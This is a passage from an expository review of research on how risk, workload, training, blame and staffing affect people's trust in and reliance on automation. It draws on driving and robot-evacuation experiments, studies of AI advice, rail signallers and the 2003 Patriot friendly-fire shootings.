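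In a third drive, with no added rain and no threat to pay, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by 31% among the half of drivers who met these failures early in the drive and by 35% among the half who met them late, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Similarly, average trust was 34% lower in the high-risk drive than in the low-risk drive. The comparison is rough because the swerves in the third drive were much more severe, but it shows that drivers can lose about a third of their trust without any change in the weather or the stakes.

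Trust also recovered among drivers who met the failures early. It was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it had fully recovered by the end of the drive. Monitoring rose when the failure began and dropped as soon as it ended, whereas trust recovered slowly. Ebinger and colleagues say their data cannot show whether drivers simply adjust their monitoring less gradually or whether trust and behaviour recover in different ways. They had expected an early failure to do more harm than a late one, because a driver with more experience of the system should find a failure easier to understand. In the high-risk drive, by contrast, a new swerve came every few minutes, so trust had little time to recover.

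Another weakness is that everyone did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues reply that trust and reliance usually grow with use, so the order should have worked against their result. But they also told the drivers that each drive used a different version of the automation, which weakens this reply. Drivers who believed this had less reason to carry their trust over from the first drive, and would have taken four swerves as a sign that the second version was worse. Tiredness or boredom with the videos could also have made people look up more on the second drive.

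The practical finding still holds despite these weaknesses. Drivers facing bad weather and an unsteady car took over more often and watched the road more, as a safety engineer would want. But the experiment cannot show how much of the change came from danger, because the danger and the quality of the automation changed together.

### Raising the danger without changing the machine

In a virtual-reality experiment published in 2023, researchers in Berlin came closer to changing only the danger. Their 65 participants rode a capsule up a mast on another planet and walked across a ramp to reset equipment. Before stepping out, they had to work out the state of the atmosphere and coat the ramp to match. If they chose the wrong coating, the ramp cracked, and anyone who didn't get back in time fell. Everyone did the task with the ramp half a metre up and 70 metres up, and the researchers balanced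 which height came first.

An automated aid gave 34 participants a complete diagnosis. The other 31 had an aid that only narrowed the possibilities, so they still had to read some instruments. Both aids were always right, but participants knew only that the aids were very reliable, and had instructions to check them.

Participants felt more at risk at 70 metres than at half a metre, but they trusted the aids about the same at both heights. However, people whose aid gave a complete diagnosis checked more of the instruments at 70 metres, and their average time per trial rose from 38.7 to 42.6 seconds. Their checking declined over the session at both heights, but much less steeply at 70 metres.

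Stuck and colleagues would expect this pattern from situational risk, which affects whether people act on their trust but not the trust itself. The pattern fits the expected-cost view equally well, because four seconds of checking is a small effort to avoid a long fall. However, the participants were checking the aid, not refusing its help. Someone who reads two instruments and then follows the aid's recommendation has relied on it more carefully, so saying only that she relied on it less would be misleading. The researchers also left out the three most reliant participants, who never checked anything.

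An earlier experiment varied the costs of errors and of checking an imperfect decision aid. Sixteen people aged 65 to 74 and sixteen aged 18 to 28 used the aid in a counting task, where reliance meant agreeing with it without doing the count themselves. People relied on the aid less when the cost of errors was higher, and the younger group adjusted more than the older one. Both groups tended to rely on the aid less than they should have. People also reportedly relied on it more when the cost of checking was low. The expected-cost view predicts the reverse, because a low cost of checking makes it more attractive to do the count oneself.

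Results on route advice are mixed. Perkins and colleagues (2010) found that people relied less on automated route planning when a cover story described hazards on the road. In a military navigation task by Lyons and Stokes (2012), a higher chance of attack led people to rely more on an automated tool and less on a human adviser. But the adviser gave no reasons, and when the risk was high his route always went against the record of past attacks. People may have preferred the tool simply because its advice made more sense. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) extended this experiment to cover workload as well as risk.

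### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known evidence that people keep relying on automation in danger comes from a staged fire. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports a Georgia Tech experiment in which 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room to fill in a survey. For some volunteers, the robot first entered the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

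All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. The other volunteers took part in smaller trials with different failures. Paul Robinette, who ran the study, told R&D World that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. Some followed even when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

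These results don't show that danger increased reliance, because everyone faced the smoke and there was no calmer group for comparison. Following the robot was also less foolish than it sounds. The smoke was in the hallway that led back to the entrance, so a person may sensibly have tried another way out. A volunteer who suspected a drill had nothing to lose by following the robot.

The researchers suspect that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. That would support the pressure view, since the volunteers would have deferred to the robot without judging its record. They may also have weighed the consequences of not following it. If staying put seems deadly and nobody knows the building well, even a guide with a poor record may seem better than none.

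The same group had also tested people in an online maze, with quite different results. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two experiments in which people had to find the exit of a simulated building twice, each time with or without a guide robot. In one, 106 people could earn a bonus of $1 a round, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and disappeared after 90. In the other, 129 people had to get out within 60 seconds to "survive" an emergency. In some groups, the robot took a long detour in the first round or stopped in a corner with no exit.

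| | Money at stake | Simulated survival at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot in the first round | 84.9% | 69.8% |
| Chose it again after it had done well | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Chose it again after it had failed | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| Correlation between trusting and choosing it in the second round | 0.42 | 0.75 |

After the robot failed, the share of people who said they trusted it fell by 53 percentage points in both experiments. But the failure clearly changed what people did only in the simulated emergency. When money was at stake, many people chose a robot they said they did not trust, often out of curiosity. Whether the robot had taken a detour or never reached the exit made no difference to trust or use.

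In the maze, about half the people abandoned a failed robot in an imaginary fire, while nobody did in the main experiment in the building. The alternatives to following the robot may partly explain the difference. Participants in the maze were told that about half of people survived without the robot, so anyone who thought their chances with a failed robot were worse than that had a clear reason to go alone. The volunteers in the building had no such figure. Participants in the maze also chose before they set off, whereas those in the building found the robot already pointing the way and had to decide for themselves to ignore it.

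### Creating risk in the laboratory

Robinette and colleagues conclude that money may be a poor way to create risk in research on trust. Only about half the people in their first experiment named money as their main motive, and the others cared more about speed or having fun. They also note that the same sum is a bigger risk for a poor student than for a wealthy person.

Participants in the "high-risk" simulated emergency received $2 whether or not they got out, so they had nothing real to lose, while the "low-risk" group believed it could lose money. Comments such as "Burning building, needed to get out" suggest that some participants took the story seriously, though others compared it to chasing a high score. The two experiments also recruited participants separately and used different robots, and the one in the emergency had waving arms and emergency signs. The difference between 84.9%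 and 69.8% may therefore be partly a reaction to the robot or to the story about it.

Risk seems to affect whether an operator's trust shows in her behaviour at all. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) reports an experiment in which 88 people flew a simulated aircraft while a second system warned them of problems. The system was right 90% or 60% of the time, and its errors were mostly false alarms for some people and mostly misses for others. The researchers told the high-risk group, but not the low-risk group, that poor performance would mean staying longer without extra pay.

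False alarms made people less likely to answer alarms, while misses made them less willing to relax when the system was silent. The researchers estimated that false alarms discouraged people from answering partly by reducing their trust in the system's purpose, but only in the high-risk group. This result should make researchers wary of experiments in which nothing is at stake, because a weak link between trust and reliance there may not hold for operators with something to lose. The result needs repeating, though, because each risk group had only 44 people, who were divided again by type of error.

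The two accounts of the experiment also differ on which risk makes trust matter. In *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, the dissertation based on the same 88 people, Chancey (2016) says that people must recognise "the risk associated with non-dependence" for trust to matter, whereas the article refers to "an element of risk for dependence". The threat of extra time covers both risks, because participants could do badly by answering false alarms or by ignoring real ones. The experiment therefore can't show which risk made trust matter.

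Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton found a result similar to the low-risk one in their own experiment. Participants ignored how the automation behaved and attended only to how often it raised an alarm. The researchers attribute this to the simple rewards and the lack of an explicit penalty for trusting the automation.

Real operators could check automation either more or less than these participants did. A pilot who accepts a bad recommendation can die of it, so she has a stronger reason to check than a student wearing a headset. The Berlin researchers infer that experiments without stakes probably exaggerate how much capable automation reduces checking. But their participants felt less at risk by the end of the session, especially at 70 metres. If a simulated drop feels less dangerous after an hour or so, an operator who has handled dangerous cargo for ten years may check her planner no more than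 a student would. Researchers can't ethically settle this by exposing people to real harm, though incident records and observation at work could help.

### AI advice when the stakes are high

Recent research on AI advice seldom tests whether higher risk makes people rely less. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, searched for studies of AI decision support that involved risk or conflicting information, and selected six. By their account, only one manipulated risk, and four did not measure whether people's behaviour changed after the AI made errors or its performance got worse. In most of the studies, the risk was fictional and had no material consequences. Six studies are too few to represent the field, and the search deliberately excluded work on clinical workflow, but the gap is still notable in studies chosen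 for their focus on risk.

The one study of the six that varied risk, by Fahnenstich and colleagues (2024), compared advice from an AI with advice from a person. When the risk was high, people's trust in the AI fell relative to their trust in the person, but their reliance changed less than their stated trust. In the Berlin experiment, by contrast, trust held steady and behaviour changed. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in another of the six, let the AI make mistakes, and again reliance fell less than trust.

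A gap of this kind is a problem for the threshold view, on which lower trust and higher risk should both reduce reliance, but less of one if people start well above the threshold. An operator whose trust drops from very high to fairly high may still trust the planner enough to use it, and her behaviour will not change until her trust falls further. Trust is also a weak predictor of reliance. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, found that trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in how far they followed AI advice, though it did not vary the stakes.

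Stakes can also make one kind of advice more useful than another. In *Knowing When to Pass*, Elder and colleagues gave people AI recommendations on whether to place risky bets, under payoffs that encouraged betting. The advice improved results, but people undervalued it, and it barely changed how many risks they took. A more reliable AI increased reliance but not compliance. The advice was most valuable when it told people not to bet. An operator under pressure to launch might similarly gain more from a planner's warning not to fly than from its approval of a flight she would have made anyway.

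### Whether it matters what is at risk

Sorting the experiments by what people stood to lose removes some of the conflict between them.

| Experiment | Main danger | Alternative to following the machine | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway in rain | Bad weather and automation errors together | Drive by hand | More takeovers and monitoring |
| Ramp at 70 metres | A wrong diagnosis | Read the instruments | More checking |
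| Counting task | A wrong answer | Count for oneself | Less reliance |
| Maze with a simulated fire | Not getting out in time | Go alone, with about an even chance | Less initial use than with money at stake |
| Building with artificial smoke | Not getting out | The marked exit, past the smoke | Almost everyone followed, with no low-risk group |

In the driving, ramp and counting experiments, much of the danger came from accepting the machine's errors, and people could do something about it themselves. They relied less on the machine or checked it more. In the smoke-filled building, the apparent danger was failing to get out, and nearly everyone followed the robot. The maze experiment does not fit this pattern. Failing to get out was the danger there too, but fewer people chose the robot than when only money was at stake. Explaining these results therefore requires knowing both what is at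 risk and how good the alternative seems. This favours the expected-cost and interdependence views over a threshold that ignores alternatives, but not decisively, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

None of these experiments raised only the cost of not relying, which would test the expected-cost view against the threshold view. In the earlier aircraft example, planning a route by hand on a quiet day costs 3 units and using the planner costs 4. If an experimenter raised the cost of a manual error from 100 units to 300 and left the cost of the planner's errors at 100, planning by hand would cost 7 units at the operator's 2% error rate, and using the planner would still cost 4. On the expected-cost view she should then switch to the planner, but on the threshold view she should continue by hand because neither her trust nor the danger of relying has changed.

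## How workload and task difficulty change reliance

Workload experiments come closer to the missing test, because extra work can make manual control worse without changing the automation. When a storm gives an operator eight routes to plan instead of one, she may rely more on the automated planner because she has come to trust it more. She may also rely on it more because she has lost confidence in her own planning or has no time to plan by hand, and neither of these reasons involves a change in her opinion of the planner.

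Workload can increase without the task becoming harder. Eight routine routes are no more difficult for the automated planner than one, but a route through shifting icing cloud may be difficult for both the planner and the user. Under the expected-cost rule, extra difficulty favours the planner only if it harms the user's planning more than the planner's. If the storm in the earlier example also raised the planner's error rate from 4% to 14%, the expected cost per route would be 14 units with the planner and 11 by hand.

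### More aircraft to direct

In *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, Daly (2002) varied the workload of 40 air force officers and cadets who directed friendly aircraft against enemy ones in a simulation. They could direct each aircraft by hand, which took at least three mouse clicks, or accept the system's recommendations, either singly or all together from a menu. Half of them had about two and a half times as many aircraft to handle as the others. Half of each group read beforehand that the system had been down after an attack and that its recommendations might be unreliable.

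| Group | Trust afterwards (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, low load | 4.72 | 82% |
| No warning, high load | 4.90 | 84% |
| Warning, low load | 3.54 | 42% |
| Warning, high load | 3.38 | 62% |

Among people who had read the warning, the heavier load raised use of the system by 20 percentage points, although they doubted the system and trusted it no more than under the lighter load. Both the pressure view and the expected-cost view predict this, the latter because directing more aircraft by hand is slower and probably worse.

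Daly suggests that busy people lose track of the situation and fall back on the faster method. But everyone who read the warning remembered it, confirming afterwards that it had mentioned an attack. He did not measure self-confidence, so the experiment cannot show whether people doubted their own ability or just ran out of time.

He also concludes that a heavy load weakens the link between trust and use. The evidence for this is weaker, because he compared the groups in pairs and did not directly test whether load mattered more to people who had read the warning. When calculated from his figures, the difference between the two effects of load (20 points and 2 points) falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People who had not read the warning were also already accepting over 80% of recommendations, which left less room for an increase.

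Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) also linked higher workload to more reliance on automation, according to Pearson and colleagues. This may not be independent support, since Biros supervised Daly's thesis and Gunsch sat on its committee. Daly cites experiments by Riley (1996) as finding that people are slower to start using automation they distrust. The average effect of workload is a poor guide to what one operator will do. Parasuraman and Riley warned that workload, trust and risk interact, and that people differ so much that their use of automation is hard to predict.

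### Whether a heavy workload changes trust

Trust stayed the same under a heavier workload in Daly's experiment, but other researchers have found it lower or higher. Pearson and colleagues asked 126 students to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map of bomb explosions and insurgent activity suggested one route, but an intelligence officer recommended another in a 30-second video. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. For each standard deviation increase in workload, trust was a quarter of a standard deviation lower.

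Sato and colleagues (2020), by contrast, found higher trust when people did demanding multitasking that involved risk. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) cites that study as evidence that trust rises with task difficulty.

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups of researchers studied different kinds of demand. A person with several tasks to do at once can gain a lot from automation that takes one of them over. The students choosing a convoy route had only one decision to make, and the map added to their work because they had to study it to find out which route it favoured, whereas the officer simply told them. Pearson and colleagues similarly suggest that the effort of assessing the map may have outweighed its benefits.

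Their result is also weak evidence that workload lowers trust. They asked about workload after the decision, using a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, and did not vary it. A student who could not make sense of the map would probably have found the task harder and trusted the map less, so the confusion could explain both answers. The workload questions also had low internal consistency, 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.87 or more for the trust questionnaires. Pearson and colleagues suspect the cause was the question about physical effort, which made little sense for a task done with a mouse.

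They also asked students a single question about how risky the situation was. Students who thought it was riskier trusted the officer more but did not trust the map any more or less. Lyons and Stokes found that people relied more on the map under higher risk. These results do not directly contradict each other, because Lyons and Stokes recorded which advice people followed and did not measure trust.

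### Self-confidence and perceived workload

Lower self-confidence probably explains a busy operator's reliance on automation better than higher trust does. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, a doctoral thesis at Colorado State University, tested this explanation in three experiments in which people could choose whether to use automation. The choice matters because earlier research had linked task difficulty to reliance mainly for aids that were always present. The few studies of automation that people switched on themselves suggested that difficulty made no difference.

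In the first experiment, people did two warehouse-management tasks at once, in an easier and a harder version. They used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. The harder version neither reduced self-confidence nor increased use of the automation. This is consistent with the idea that extra work increases reliance by lowering self-confidence, but the harder version may also have left people enough time to manage without help.

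In the thesis's second experiment, people looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Patton and colleagues describe a similar task, in which the participant moves a ship one step at a time and watches how six others respond. One of the six either closes in or copies the participant's movements, and about a quarter of all ship movements are random. Without help, people identify the right ship and its behaviour only about half the time. In the thesis experiment, use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels, so a difference in difficulty may affect reliance once it is large enough to notice. However, Patton asked about trust and self-confidence only at the end, so could not trace how either changed from level to level.

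The third experiment used the same task to separate the problem's difficulty from how hard people found it. Perceived workload and changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence both affected use of the automation. Two operators planning the same eight routes may therefore make different choices if only one of them feels overwhelmed.

People may rely more on an aid when they believe a task is difficult, even if it isn't. In a visual search study by Schwark and colleagues, people were more likely to use an aid when the researchers labelled the task difficult, whatever its actual difficulty. But when the tasks labelled difficult also carried higher rewards, people relied more on themselves. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite this as a sign that the perceived importance of a task matters as well as its difficulty.

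### Why harder problems can reduce reliance

People have more reason to want help with a hard problem, but an automated aid is also more likely to get it wrong. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes two opposing effects on reliance. A person who finds a problem hard may depend on the aid even when she would do better alone, which Wickens and Dixon compare to clinging to a "concrete life preserver". But if she notices the aid's mistakes, she may lose trust in it and reject advice that would have helped her.

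Pharmer and colleagues expected the first effect to be stronger. In their second experiment, 56 students steered a ship on a screen to avoid collisions, while an aid advised them which way to turn. A problem was hard when turning left and turning right would leave nearly the same distance between the ships. The students had eight seconds to choose each time, so hard problems required finer judgement but not more work. The researchers made the aid err more often on hard problems, as a real one probably would.

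| Problem | Aid's advice was right | Students followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 59% | 64% |

Students followed the aid less on harder problems, contrary to the prediction. Pharmer and colleagues infer that students learned from their scores that the aid did badly on hard problems, so they trusted it less and followed it less on those problems. The researchers also suspect that students overrated their own ability on hard problems. But they asked about trust only once, at the end of the session, so they did not observe trust falling as problems got harder.

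At least some of the drop has a simpler explanation. The students did not record their own answers before seeing the advice, so "following" it includes cases in which they would have made the same turn anyway. Suppose a student ignores the aid and judges 80% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones correctly. She will agree with the aid on 80% of the easy problems, where it is always right, but on only about 52% of the hard ones if their errors are unrelated. Her apparent compliance falls by 28 percentage points with no change in her reliance on the aid.

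If those invented figures were close to the truth, the real students relied on the aid more when problems were hard, because they followed it 64% of the time and chance alone would produce 52% agreement. To check those figures, the researchers would have had to test students on the same problems without the aid.

Half the students also saw a confidence rating for each of the aid's recommendations. Seeing the ratings made no significant difference to compliance or trust. This may be partly because the ratings understated how much more accurate the aid was on easy problems. They ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the aid's actual accuracy ranged from 59% to 100%.

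Zhang and colleagues avoided one of these problems by varying task difficulty separately from the aid's accuracy. Their participants decided whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, while an aid shown as a cartoon figure suggested an answer. One aid was right 82% of the time and another only 50%. In the first experiment, 36 students used each aid in a separate session and also did the task unaided. Their accuracy was 8 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice on hard shapes, and 4 points lower on easy ones. The advice therefore influenced them more when the shapes were harder to judge.

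Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who got fewer than half the hard shapes right when the better aid gave wrong advice, because they judged that these students were not engaging with the task. But these students were also the most likely to have been following the aid, so the results may understate how much some people relied on it.

The researchers also measured whether advice made decisions more efficient, using a ratio called the capacity coefficient:

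C(t) = ln F<sub>unaided</sub>(t) / ln F<sub>aided</sub>(t)

F(t) is the proportion of responses made by time t. If people have made half their responses by 600 milliseconds without an aid and 60% with one, the coefficient at that time is about 1.36. The aid speeds people up when the coefficient is above 1 and slows them down when it is below 1. In the first experiment, the aids made little overall difference to efficiency, though they helped more with hard shapes than with easy ones. Wrong advice on easy shapes slowed people down.

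The second experiment, with another 36 students, mixed the aids and the unaided trials in random order. Difficulty no longer affected efficiency, perhaps because students could not keep track of which aid was reliable when the aid changed from one shape to the next. The better aid still improved accuracy on hard shapes but made no significant difference on easy ones.

The two sets of experiments are compatible if people become more open to advice as tasks get harder but discount advice they have learned is poor. In both, people received feedback after every decision, which made the aid's errors easy to see. The operator may not learn that a route was bad until hours later, if at all, so her need for help may influence her more than the planner's mistakes do. Zhang and colleagues also note from earlier research that errors on easy problems can damage trust more than errors on hard ones, because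 people notice them more readily. A planner that sends an aircraft the wrong way on a clear day may lose her trust faster than one that makes several mistakes in a storm.

### Missed failures during multitasking

Workload also affects how closely people watch automation once they are using it. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation over four half-hour sessions. Participants kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the system for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the ones it missed.

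Some people used automation that caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, while others used automation that alternated every ten minutes between catching a low share and a high one. After about 20 minutes, people using the automation with constant reliability were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people noticed nearly all of them, whether or not the automation's reliability changed. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise links complacency, meaning too little checking of automation, to manual tasks that compete for attention.

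A busy person has to neglect something, so checking automation too little doesn't necessarily mean trusting it too much. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) report an earlier version of the experiment with 24 people. Participants were told to concentrate on the two manual tasks while also supervising the automation, so those who seldom looked at the gauges were partly following instructions.

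That experiment allows a rough estimate of how useful checking was. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, and each lasted ten seconds if nobody corrected it. To be sure of catching every malfunction the automation missed, a person had to look at the gauges about 60 times in ten minutes. That works out to about 30 looks per catch with the more reliable automation, which missed 2 malfunctions in that time, and about 9 with the less reliable automation, which missed 7. Someone dividing her attention sensibly might therefore check the more reliable automation less often.

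People with unchanging automation apparently did not adjust their checking to what it would gain them, since they did about equally badly whether the automation missed 2 malfunctions or 7. People whose automation alternated between the two levels had just as many failures to catch on average, but caught a larger share of them. They did not do significantly worse on the manual tasks, which suggests that the others could have checked more often without doing much worse on those tasks.

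Parasuraman and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed attitude that people form when they first meet a device and that repetition then strengthens. On this account, the workload from the manual tasks makes it harder to check the automation, and automation that never changes leads people to decide early that they don't need to check it. This belief resembles trust, but it doesn't fit well with trust based on performance, because people formed it even about automation that missed 7 of 16 malfunctions.

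*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compares how people monitored automation in a similar flight simulation with the best possible strategy. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and its best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. By this standard, people monitored inefficiently when the automation's reliability was constant and high. But this result depends on the penalties in the model. If checking the gauges takes time from something more important, checking less often may be right when the automation fails less often.

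The results from the end of the 1992 experiment are harder to explain as a sensible division of attention. In the last 20 minutes, the automation stopped detecting malfunctions, so people had to catch all 16 in each ten-minute period themselves, and checking the gauges became far more valuable. People who had worked with unchanging automation began to notice more of the malfunctions, but they still missed more than those whose automation had varied.

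## What organisational requirements do to the decision

Instructions may have affected how closely people watched their gauges in the flight simulation. Employers can influence reliance in the same way over years. A manager can order operators to use a route planner, cut staff until nobody has time to plan by hand, or blame operators only for their own mistakes rather than the planner's.

### Orders, staffing, blame, training and talk

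| What the organisation does | Perceived risk | Need to trust | Freedom to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the operator to use the planner | Unchanged, unless she takes the order as a sign that somebody has tested it | Higher, because refusing now carries a penalty | Smaller, though she can still disobey |
| Staffs the station as if the planner always works | Not relying becomes riskier, because each person has more to do | Higher | None, if one person cannot do the work by hand |
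| Decides who takes the blame | Whichever choice the employer punishes becomes riskier for her | Higher, if the employer punishes only manual errors | Formally unchanged |
| Trains her | Relying seems safer if the course leaves out the planner's faults | Higher, if the course neglects manual planning | Smaller in practice, if she never learns when to override |
| Lets colleagues pass on their opinions | Higher or lower, depending on their stories | Higher, if they will not help until she has tried the planner | Formally unchanged |

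An order can change trust as well as behaviour. For *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) interviewed ten people who work in British defence and security. One, with 23 years in the air force, said, "I trust something because I'm told to." That may be reasonable if the people giving the order have tested the system, since the order is then evidence that it works. But the person who obeys usually can't see how good the testing was. Less senior interviewees tended to describe complete trust, while pilots relied more on their own ability to take over. Ten interviews cannot show whether rank, training or the job itself explains the difference.

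Staffing is harder to resist than an order. An operator who thinks an order is dangerous can refuse it and accept a reprimand, but refusing an order won't give her enough time to plan eight routes.

Blame can change whether an operator should use automation, even when her employer expresses no preference. On a quiet day in the earlier aircraft example, the operator's expected loss is 3 units if she plans a route by hand and 4 if she uses the planner, so she should plan by hand. Suppose her employer reprimands her for her own errors but not for the planner's, and she minds a reprimand as much as losing 100 units. Her 2% error rate raises the expected loss from planning by hand to 5, so she should use the planner, even though its error rate is 4%. If her employer also reprimands her for the planner's errors, the expected loss from using it rises to 8, and she should plan by hand.

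Colleagues affect both her opinion of the planner and her alternatives to it. One defence interviewee said that somebody always has a story about a satnav and distrusts other systems because of it. In a survey for CNBC, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 23% of workers who use AI had told a colleague to ask an AI before coming to them. A worker told this has lost one alternative to the AI, whatever he thinks of it.

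### Rail signallers who could switch the automation off

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied operators whose employer left them considerable choice. Signallers in Britain use a system called Automated Route Setting, which sets train routes from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. A signaller can switch it off, disable it over one stretch of track, or set a route before the system does. The system doesn't show which route it is about to set, so the signaller has to judge from experience when to step in.

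The researchers observed 21 signallers at four control centres, all men with at least five years' experience of the system. They made 24 observations of 90 minutes each, three at each of eight workstations, and noted every five seconds whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling. Each signaller also rated his agreement with 19 statements about the system, including "I trust ARS".

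Signallers spent an average of 48% of their time monitoring and 9% intervening. Intervention time ranged from 1% to 19%, although signallers at the same workstation dealt with nearly the same trains. Overall trust was neutral, and three signallers strongly disagreed that they trusted the system. Signallers agreed that it worked well in normal conditions but thought it poor during disruption, and most considered it less competent than themselves. Still, only one chose not to use it.

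The signallers could leave the system on for routine trains and overrule it where they expected trouble, so they had to trust it with only the easier part of the job. This explains near-universal use despite neutral trust more simply than the pressure view does. The threshold view can also explain it if signallers compare trust with risk for each train. Laboratory experiments that offer only "on" and "off" would not detect this selective use.

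Balfe and colleagues then compared the signallers who intervened least at each workstation with those who intervened most. Those who intervened least trusted the system more, found it more predictable and were more likely to say that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ in how competent they thought it was. None of the ratings differed between signallers who monitored a lot and those who monitored little.

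The researchers conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical work. This slightly overstates the evidence, because everyone in the study used the same dependable system, so differences in reliability could explain little of the variation between them. The researchers also compared only eight signallers who intervened little with five who intervened a lot. They found nine significant differences in 57 tests, covering 19 statements for each of three activities, where chance alone would produce about three. One signaller intervened much more on one day than on another at the same workstation, though both days ran smoothly, so the amount of intervention is not a fixed habit.

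Local customs do not clearly explain the differences either. The researchers chose one centre for its reputation for using the system little and another for its reputation for using it a lot. Signallers at the first centre spent 9% and 12% of their time intervening at its two workstations, and those at the second spent 4% and 13%.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army gave the crews of its Patriot air-defence system much less practice in doubting the automation. In its automatic mode, Patriot can identify a target and fire at it unless an operator intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft.

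The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's radar display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The Tornado's identification equipment did not reply to Patriot's signal, most likely because of a power failure that the airmen could not see. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

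Commanders then put the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode, apparently to get a second look before it fired. Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes what happened next in *Patriot Wars*. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director meant only to prepare them, but the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

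The evidence about training and doctrine is strong because British and American investigators agree. The Ministry of Defence found that crews learned to fire early and trust the system, and practised on generic threats instead of learning to recognise false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, also found that the army trained operators to trust the software and that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that earlier tests had shown Patriot misidentifying aircraft, but the army did not build this into crews' training and tended to put inexperienced people in key posts.

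This doctrine suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in 20,000 for a missile, it would have produced about two false missile tracks alongside the nine real ones. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to look for other evidence before firing.

Investigators learned much less about what the operators believed. The phrase "absolute trust in automation" was a judgement of the crews, not a measurement, by Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to review the shootings. The closest evidence is an official summary of the F/A-18 case, quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database. The summary says that matching reports from two batteries made operators "increasingly confident" in what they were seeing. Agreement between two sources is normally a good reason for confidence, but less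 so if the same interference affected both.

The crew that shot down the Tornado may therefore have trusted Patriot too much, as Hawley holds, or they may have followed a drill under the threat of being hit. Even a crew with serious doubts might have fired, because ignoring a real missile could have killed them. The F/A-18 case may not have been a decision to rely on automation, since the tactical director did not intend to fire. Training was only one of several problems. The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, including overly broad criteria for identifying missiles and a battery operating without its own communications equipment. The Defense Science Board says the data were often too poor to establish exactly what had failed.

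### Who takes the blame

Military authorities treated the people involved in the two shootings differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news article, reports that investigators found no negligence in the Tornado case, because the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. In the F/A-18 case, an army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the army had trained them to do.

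An operator who hears of both outcomes learns that following the system is safe only if nobody later decides that she should have overridden it. American policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley says that in practice this could mean little more than having somebody at the console. The operator is then responsible for a decision that her training has not prepared her to make.

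After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force barred the crews from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. This made another friendly-fire incident less likely, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for crews to ask first. Because the crews could not decide to fire on their own, their opinion of Patriot no longer mattered much.

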